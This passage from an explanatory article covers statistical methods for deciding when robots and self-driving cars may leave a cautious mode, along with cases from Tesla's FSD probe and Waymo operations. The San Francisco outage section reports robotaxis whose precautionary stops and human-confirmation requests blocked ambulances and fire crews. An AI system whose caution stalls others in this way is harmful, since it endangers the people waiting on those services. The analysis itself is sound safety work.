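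Engineers can also measure the detection rate on single frames and use it to calculate how often a fast approach would miss a door. If the camera detects doors in 60 percent of frames and a fast approach has five usable frames, the chance of missing a door in all five is 0.4⁵, or 1 percent, assuming that misses are independent between frames. But if the camera can't detect 3 percent of doors in any frame, the true figure is about 4 percent. Replay does not need the independence assumption, because the frames that remain keep whatever correlation they had.

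But the replayed frames were recorded at low speed, so they have too little motion blur. The door frame in the earlier example smears across 3 pixels at low speed and 6 at full speed, and removing frames does not add the missing blur. Software can blur the images, but it may not reproduce the way a particular robot shakes at a particular speed. The engineers could check the blurred images against a few hundred taken at full speed in an empty corridor.

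Replay also cannot reproduce how people would have reacted. A pedestrian who walked calmly past the slow robot might have jumped aside or stopped suddenly in front of a fast one. Engineers can simulate those reactions, but the answer then depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad keep a separate count for each speed band in their example log. Two consecutive decisions, at 14.9 and 15.1 metres per second, go into different counts because the boundary is at 15. Keeping the counts separate seems a sensible default, since anyone who combines two bands is assuming that the failure probability is the same in both.

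### Running the fast-mode software silently

The fast mode may use different software, such as a smaller model that runs faster. While the slow-mode software steers, the robot can run the fast-mode software in the background and log the commands it would have given. Engineers call this silent testing or shadow mode. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, examines the method for automated cars. Road tests and simulations of these cars take great effort, and critics still doubt the results.

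Silent running tests new software on real scenes without any risk from its mistakes, but only at the speed the robot is actually driving. As in a replay, the images lack the blur they would have at full speed. The comparison also becomes less useful once the silent software disagrees with the software driving the robot. If the slow-mode software stops the robot at a door that the silent software has missed, nobody can observe whether the silent software would have detected the door half a metre later at full speed.

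For the delivery robot, a person could drive it by joystick at full speed while the fast-mode software runs without controlling it. The blur and frame spacing would be real, and the driver would brake for the doors. This takes working hours, and the driver's habits affect the data, since a careful person may turn away from a pane earlier than the robot would.

### Raising the speed in small steps

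The robot could instead go from 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second, operate there without failures for a while, and then speed up again. This works if a small increase in speed can only cause a small increase in the failure probability. To reduce the number of tests a car needs, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) similarly assumes that a car that passes one test case will very probably pass others close to it in difficulty. The assumed probability of failure in an untested case is lower when the car has passed more of the neighbouring cases, and when the case is easier.

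The assumption fails where the robot crosses a physical limit. The ultrasonic sensor has a range of 0.6 metres, which lets the robot stop in time from 0.70 metres per second but not from 0.71. The sensor prevents every collision with a pane that the camera misses until the robot exceeds that limit. The robot then hits every such pane, and its failure probability jumps from zero to 4 percent. Engineers can calculate such limits from the stopping distance, and should do so before they choose the steps.

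Raising the speed in small steps still reduces the damage in such a case. At 0.75 metres per second, the ultrasonic warning comes too late to prevent a collision, but the robot brakes to about 0.34 metres per second before it touches the glass. A robot that went straight from half speed to full speed would hit the glass at about 0.9 metres per second.

Developers can apply the same approach to places as well as speeds. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models how often a car has risky events in different environments. The method uses the results so far to choose the next environment from a permitted set, taking into account how much developers would learn there. Testing cars in random environments would also eventually give accurate estimates, but it might take many trials and be very risky.

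### Confidence bootstrapping

The first runs at full speed are still risky no matter what engineers learn from logs of slow operation, so somebody has to decide how many to allow. Confidence bootstrapping is a method for setting that number. The system operates on a small scale, and if it has no failures, that record justifies a limited amount of further operation, after which the process repeats.

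*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the idea for aircraft. A new type may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights. The tests cannot support a prediction for the type's whole life, but together with prior confidence in the software they may support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

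Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked this out mathematically for self-driving vehicles. They ask how much longer a system can operate before the probability of a mishap exceeds an accepted level, and call the answer the confidence horizon. The calculation starts with the engineers' prior confidence P that the system has no fault that could ever cause the mishap. If it does have such a fault, it fails with an unknown probability q per encounter. After n clean encounters, the probability of at least one failure in the next m is

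(1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Because q is unknown, the method follows conservative Bayesian inference and uses the value that makes this probability largest. A high q would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low q is unlikely to cause one soon, so the worst value is in between. For P = 90 percent and 300 encounters without a failure, the worst q for the next 1,500 encounters is about 1 in 800, which gives a 6 percent probability of a failure among them.

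The result depends only on P and on the ratio of future to past encounters. The table applies Bishop and colleagues' figures to a robot with 300 clean encounters that needs 95 percent confidence of no failure.

| Prior confidence that the system has no such fault | Further encounters it may have |
|---|---|
| 93% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 1,500 |
| 82% | 300 |
| 72% | 150 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 7% | 12 |

The engineers can start with much less confidence than the 95 percent they want to reach if the period ahead is short, but nearly all of that confidence has to come from the prior if the period is many times longer than the record.

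The prior is the main difficulty for the delivery robot. Nobody could claim to be 82 percent sure that a camera will never miss a glass door. The claim is more plausible for a simple ultrasonic stop, at speeds low enough for the robot to stop in time. Bishop and colleagues similarly expect their method to suit vehicles with a limited task in a controlled place, such as a truck in an open mine, whose safety monitor may be simple enough to verify thoroughly. For cars on public roads, they replace "no fault" with a failure probability so low that it adds almost no risk over the period in question. This version works only for short periods, unless other evidence keeps lowering that probability. If the engineers can rule out only values above 1 in 1,000, the method will treat the system as failing once in 1,000 encounters, even after a billion encounters without a failure.

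Doubt about the prior can dominate the result. Strigini (2025) gave an example in a workshop talk. Engineers are 90 percent sure that a mission fails only once in 10 million times, but if they are wrong, it may fail once in 100. The average is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. If a separate argument limits the failure probability to 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the average falls to about 1 in 100,000. Safe operation also helps. After 300 clean missions, the original doubt shrinks from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the average falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

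### Growing in stages

A horizon measured in encounters or vehicle-months is shorter in calendar time if the fleet grows. With the ratio of five from the table, a fixed fleet that has run safely for two months may run for another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total vehicle-months grow with the square of time. Past operation and the horizon together are six times past operation, so the horizon ends at √6, or about 2.45, times the elapsed time. After one safe year, the horizon is about another year and a half, at any constant production rate.

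A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which would support ten more years of operation at that fleet size. If the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The slower start gives the company more time to react to the evidence before it reaches the horizon.

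Another example starts with one test car and a prior confidence of 80 percent. The developers accept a 10 percent risk of a mishap, which allows them three times as much operation as they have already completed safely. After one safe month with one car, they run three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. These 13 car-months allow another 39, so the nine cars can continue for 4.3 months.

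No earlier record exists for the first month, so its risk could be as high as 20 percent, twice what the developers accept. Staged deployment limits the harm in that month mainly because only one car is on the road. The delivery robot's first fast passes should likewise be few and supervised. If its engineers were 82 percent confident in the fast mode, ten failure-free supervised passes would support ten unsupervised ones, then batches of 20, 40, 80 and 160, each with at most a 5 percent risk of failure. The total risk across all batches could not exceed 18 percent.

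The robot cannot count its slow passes as evidence that the fast mode is safe. The calculation requires future encounters to come from the same mix of conditions as past ones, so slow passes without a failure are evidence only about further slow driving, and the robot has to count its fast passes separately.

A single mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero, because it disproves the assumption that the system has no fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be an alarming sign. It becomes unreasonable later, because even a car that meets a target of one mishap in 100 million kilometres has a 10 percent chance of a mishap in its first 10 million and a 50 percent chance in its first 70 million. Ordinary failure rates become usable once the fleet has driven much further than that. Bishop and colleagues say their method is not yet adequate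 for the period in between.

### Evidence after an update or a change of season

A software update raises the same problem as a change of speed, because the old record comes from a system that has since changed. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant updates, and they count a change in a detector's decision threshold as such an update.

The old record remains useful if engineers have good reason to think the change did no harm. As with the move to a new city, however, a vague belief of this kind can backfire, because an extremely good old record makes it less likely that the new version is at least as good. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this by requiring "unconditional improvement", which means that engineers must be confident, to a degree φ, that the new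 version is no worse *whatever the old one's failure probability was*. Adding an independent monitor that can only stop the vehicle would qualify, since the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed.

After a very long clean record with the old version, confidence in the new one can start at φ, the confidence that the change does no harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the robot's engineers are 90 percent confident that it fails in at most 0.1 percent of encounters, and they want to claim that it fails in at most 1 percent. Without an old record, they need 83 clean encounters to be 95 percent confident in that claim. If they add an ultrasonic stop and are 95 percent sure that it does no harm, a long enough clean record with the old version gives them the same confidence with no new encounters. To reach 99 percent, they would need 183 clean encounters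 with the new version, compared with 265 if they had no old record.

Retraining the camera software would not qualify, even if it reduced the camera's misses. Suppose that before retraining, the camera missed 4 percent of doors and the ultrasonic sensor missed one in 20 of those, for a combined rate of 0.2 percent. After retraining, the camera misses only 2 percent, but most of these are awkwardly angled panes, and the ultrasonic sensor misses a quarter of them. The combined rate is now 0.5 percent, so the robot is two and a half times as dangerous even though its camera misses half as many doors. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn that repairs after an accident may make a learned system better or worse, rather than steadily improving it.

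In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) address systems that must run for a long time without any accident. They combine the operating record from before the change with prior confidence that the system has no faults. According to Salako and Muhammad, this can strengthen claims when data from after the change are scarce.

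*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) takes a similar approach to a change of season, using the example of a car that has driven in a city through the winter and now faces the summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, so the engineers are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. From 200 clean summer scenarios alone, they are 84.4 percent confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises their confidence to 89.9 percent. By the paper's estimate, the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

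The calculation carries evidence over only to conditions that are no worse than those in which it was collected. In autumn, the engineers cannot use the summer's record to support winter operation, because they cannot argue that winter will be no worse. For the same reason, they cannot use this method to apply evidence from the slow mode to the fast mode. If slower is safer in that corridor, though, a clean record at full speed also supports driving there slowly.

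### When to leave the cautious mode, and when to return

A robot that follows its latest estimate may switch back and forth between modes. In the corridor example, the two modes are equally good when the failure probability is 5 percent. Suppose the robot discounts old data by 2 percent per door and its estimate is 4.9 percent. A single miss raises the estimate to 6.8 percent, so the robot slows down. It speeds up again after 16 doors without a miss.

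Separate thresholds prevent this. If the robot speeds up below 3 percent and slows down above 8 percent, a robot that has just sped up returns to the cautious mode only after three misses close together. It then needs about 53 clean doors to leave again. The drawback is that the robot sometimes stays in the slightly worse mode. If 5 percent is a safety limit instead of a break-even point, both thresholds must be at or below it. A collision should end the fast mode at once, whatever the estimate.

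Checking the record repeatedly can also make the robot overconfident. Suppose it speeds up after 59 clean passes in a row, using replay to score what would have happened at full speed. A robot that fails on 5 percent of passes has only a 5 percent chance of completing the next 59 without a failure. But if it restarts the count after every failure, it gets a new chance each time and will reach 59 after an average of 392 passes, or about ten days at 40 doors a day. Even a robot that fails on 8 percent of passes will reach 59 in about six weeks on average.

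The robot can avoid this with an anytime-valid rule like the one Korchi and Waga use for scanning. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each success and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and speeds up when the score reaches 20. If the true failure probability is 5 percent or more and the passes are independent, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. With no failures, the robot needs 73 successes instead of 59 before it speeds up, and each failure adds about 39 more.

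After a significant update, the robot should return to the cautious mode and restart its fast-mode count, except where the engineers can justify carrying evidence over. It should do the same when winter comes, although a robot that keeps separate records for each season can start from last winter's records if its software and the building have not changed.

Frequent software updates can make this impractical. At 40 doors a day, the robot needs seven and a half days to collect the 300 clean passes that bound its failure probability at 1 percent, so with weekly updates it would never leave the cautious mode. Engineers can shorten the wait by running the new software on images that the robot recorded at full speed before the update. These images have the right blur and frame spacing, but they come only from places where the old software let the robot drive fast.

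## What have vehicles on public roads shown?

Some cars on public roads have failed to recognise that they needed to be cautious, and others have caused trouble by being cautious. Crash investigations, city records and company statements show how these failures happen. We can't use them to calculate the probability of failure per encounter, because the companies have not published the number of encounters.

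### Tesla's warning for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. FSD relies on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect conditions that impair the cameras. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls this software the degradation detection system.

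The software does much the same thing as the delivery robot's failure predictor, but FSD is a driver-assistance system. The investigation is about whether the software warns the driver in time. FSD does not estimate its own failure rate and choose a speed to match.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which Reuters' *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) describes as a required step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened that analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

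In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor uses the same cameras as the detector, a weakness it shares with the failure predictors described earlier.

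The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing a software update seven months later, the day after it submitted a report of the crash to NHTSA. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. Even if it would have prevented all three, nine crashes are so few that the true share of preventable crashes could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent. NHTSA is concerned about the updated version as well as the original.

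Nine is also probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The number of vehicles is not a substitute for the missing count of encounters, because some owners may never use FSD in fog and others may drive into low sun every morning.

### The measurements the regulator wants

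In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a list of 24 questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Several ask for the quantities that an engineer would need to work out a safe speed. For each version of the system, NHTSA wants the time between:

- the moment something that obscures the view first appears and the moment the software recognises it
- recognition and the decision to keep driving or hand over to the driver
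- first detection and the alert
- the alert and the moment the system switches off.

These delays add up. Suppose a car drives into glare at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The software takes one second to recognise the glare and another to issue the alert, and the driver takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car travels 100 metres before it starts to brake and 52 metres while braking, a total of 152 metres. If the car braked by itself as soon as the software recognised the glare, it would stop within 77 metres.

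NHTSA also asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Putting these distances into the stopping formula for the delivery robot gives a speed limit for each condition. If a car responds in half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² and detects stopped vehicles 150 metres ahead in clear air, it can drive at up to 39 m/s. If glare cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the limit falls to 16 m/s. The distances in this example are invented. A real calculation would have to use distances at which the cameras detect vehicles reliably.

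NHTSA also asks how many correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences two versions of the visibility software produced, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust the datasets contain. The agency could use these figures to calculate a miss rate on Tesla's test data, although the rate on the road might differ.

NHTSA also asks whether the number of misses changed after updates since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false braking and slowing in poor visibility. The wording suggests that FSD sometimes slows down by itself in such conditions. Drivers dislike needless slowing, and the easiest way to reduce it is to require stronger evidence before the software reacts, which tends to increase misses.

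Detecting poor visibility is of little use if the driver does not notice the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety tests. NHTSA also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including a Tesla post claiming that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". The crash reports suggest that some drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle.

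The request counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. Without such a window, a crash would go uncounted if the system switched itself off two seconds before impact. NHTSA also asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would give a crash rate per mile of FSD driving, but a separate rate for glare or fog would be possible only if Tesla also logged the conditions.

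Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the technique. It has also asked for the supporting material for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) described the investigation without reporting an outcome, and NHTSA had announced none by early December.

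### Waymo's winter driving

Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver to warn, so the software has to adjust the driving itself. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (Waymo, 2025) describes how the cars handle snow and ice. They combine cameras, radar and lidar, and use heating elements and automatic cleaning to keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. It also uses what the car senses through its contact with the road and how other road users behave. When it detects low traction, it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking.

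Waymo describes a car that responds to the condition of the road, which affects how well it can brake and steer. This is close to the cautious mode in the earlier examples, but Waymo does not say that the car tracks how often its own perception fails in that condition. A car could recognise ice perfectly and slow down for it while still missing pedestrians in falling snow at an unknown rate.

Each car also shares weather data with the rest of the fleet in its city. If one robotaxi detects ice on a bridge, the others could slow down before they reach it.

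Waymo validates the system through a combination of road driving, closed courses and simulation. On closed courses it makes cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation it can repeat rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. It then sets guidelines for when the cars may operate, based on local conditions.

This account comes from Waymo itself, and its only figures are distances. Waymo reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions and more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. If the snowy total were 50,000 miles without a serious failure, we could conclude only from the 3/n rule that such failures happen less often than about once in 17,000 miles. Simulation can add evidence only to the extent that simulated snow affects the sensors as real snow does. Waymo did not publish how often the software mistakes ice for wet road, how much the cars slow down, or how their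 crash rate changes with the weather.

Hunt (2026) reported in March that Waymo had reviewed the season's data and was adjusting its winter operations to account for issues such as charging in freezing temperatures, how cities clear their roads, and pick-up points blocked by snowbanks. In Philadelphia, the company had started with manual driving in the summer of 2025 and moved to autonomous driving with a person behind the wheel in December, a staged approach like those in the previous section.

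### Closing the service at night

A company can also be cautious by not operating in the hardest conditions. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin opened in June 2025 with hours from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved closing time to 10 p.m., then extended it to 11 p.m. in October 2026. *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* (Potter) quotes Tesla's chief executive, who says the reason is pets that are hard to see, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

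Such a rule is simple to enforce and does not require a car to detect that it cannot see. But closing time only roughly matches darkness. In early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m., so the cars still drive in the dark for nearly four hours before closing. The rule reduces how often they meet a grey cat at night, but not the chance that they fail to detect it.

Tesla can use the dark hours before closing to measure how often its cars miss animals. Adding one hour at a time is sensible if the streets in the new hour resemble those an hour earlier, but traffic, street life and the number of animals may change around midnight. Tesla has not published its detection rate for animals at night or the rate it would need to reach before running all night. Musk's explanation is a company statement about one failure mode, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether Tesla based the extra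 hour on data.

### When a whole fleet asks for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described robotaxis that stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a large power outage one Saturday. They sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

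A simple model shows how such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose 800 robotaxis share 20 remote operators, and each request takes a minute, so the operators can answer 1,200 an hour. If each car asks once an hour, as it normally does, the operators keep up. If dark traffic signals make each moving car ask twice an hour, requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, and the queue grows until about 200 cars are stopped at any moment, each for about ten minutes. Asking a person is a safe choice for one car, but an event that makes every car ask at once overwhelms the operators they share.

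SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, reports figures for the outage. By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96 percent of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a city hearing in March 2026, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. The account also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stoppages, since there were only 829 cars.

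A stoppage of a few minutes can be serious, depending on where the vehicle stops. One stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the outage. A city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it apparently on hold.

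The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA warns that its records understate the problem because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also warns that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the outage. Waymo's records could resolve some of this uncertainty, but at the hearing the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote operator supports.

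After the outage, Waymo began to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check. The safety of the change depends on how often the operators' answers differed from what the cars would have done anyway, which Waymo has not published. If the operators almost always approved, the checks added little safety and a lot of delay.

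### The traffic behind

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends that a machine that can no longer work normally should reduce its capabilities in a controlled way, for example by slowing down or asking for more supervision. This degraded mode "must not create a new physical hazard". For example, a robot arm that cuts its power may drop a heavy load, so it may first have to put the load down. The survey also recommends that the machine return to normal operation only once there is evidence that the original problem has gone.

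On a motorway, the new hazard is a rear-end collision. A following driver who is travelling at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs to notice a stationary car from 120 metres away to avoid hitting it. If the car ahead has instead slowed to 16 m/s, the limit in the glare example, 37 metres are enough. Stopping in a live lane is therefore far more dangerous than slowing down, especially in fog, when the following driver may not be able to see 120 metres. Braking gradually and leaving the lane before stopping would reduce the danger further.

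*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* adds that both cars had stopped on freeways before the impacts. Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software stopped the cars out of caution, because of a fault or for some other reason.

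Unexpected slowing does not always do much harm. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed it because the demonstrated hazard was low. This suggests that drivers behind usually cope when a car slows, but it is little evidence of what happens when a car stops and stays there.

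An agent that chooses its speed by expected loss therefore also has to estimate the risks of its cautious mode, which depend on where it is. The delivery robot can stop in an empty corridor with almost no risk. A car may have to treat "stop here", "slow down" and "pull over at the next exit" as separate actions, each with its own failure probability. It should also count harm to others, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance, which would not appear in a log of the car's own collisions.

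### What the rules require

Federal oversight in the United States works largely through investigations after a problem appears. The statute NHTSA cites in its July letter requires Tesla to answer the agency's questions about a possible defect or face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla intends to file a safety recall for each change related to the suspected defect and, if not, why. None of the provisions cited in the letter sets a minimum detection rate in fog or specifies what a car must do when its cameras fail.

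California's AB 1777 law covers how autonomous vehicles interact with emergency crews, including electronic boundaries that keep cars away from an emergency scene. In its February 2026 filing, SFMTA asked state regulators to go further and require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on the number, length and location of stoppages. It also asked them to reject companies' claims that stoppage data are confidential.

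In July 2026, China published its first mandatory national standard for highly automated cars, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027. According to Digital Trends, manufacturers will need processes for assuring safety, their systems will have to meet performance requirements for responding to hazards, and outside organisations will run confirmatory tests.
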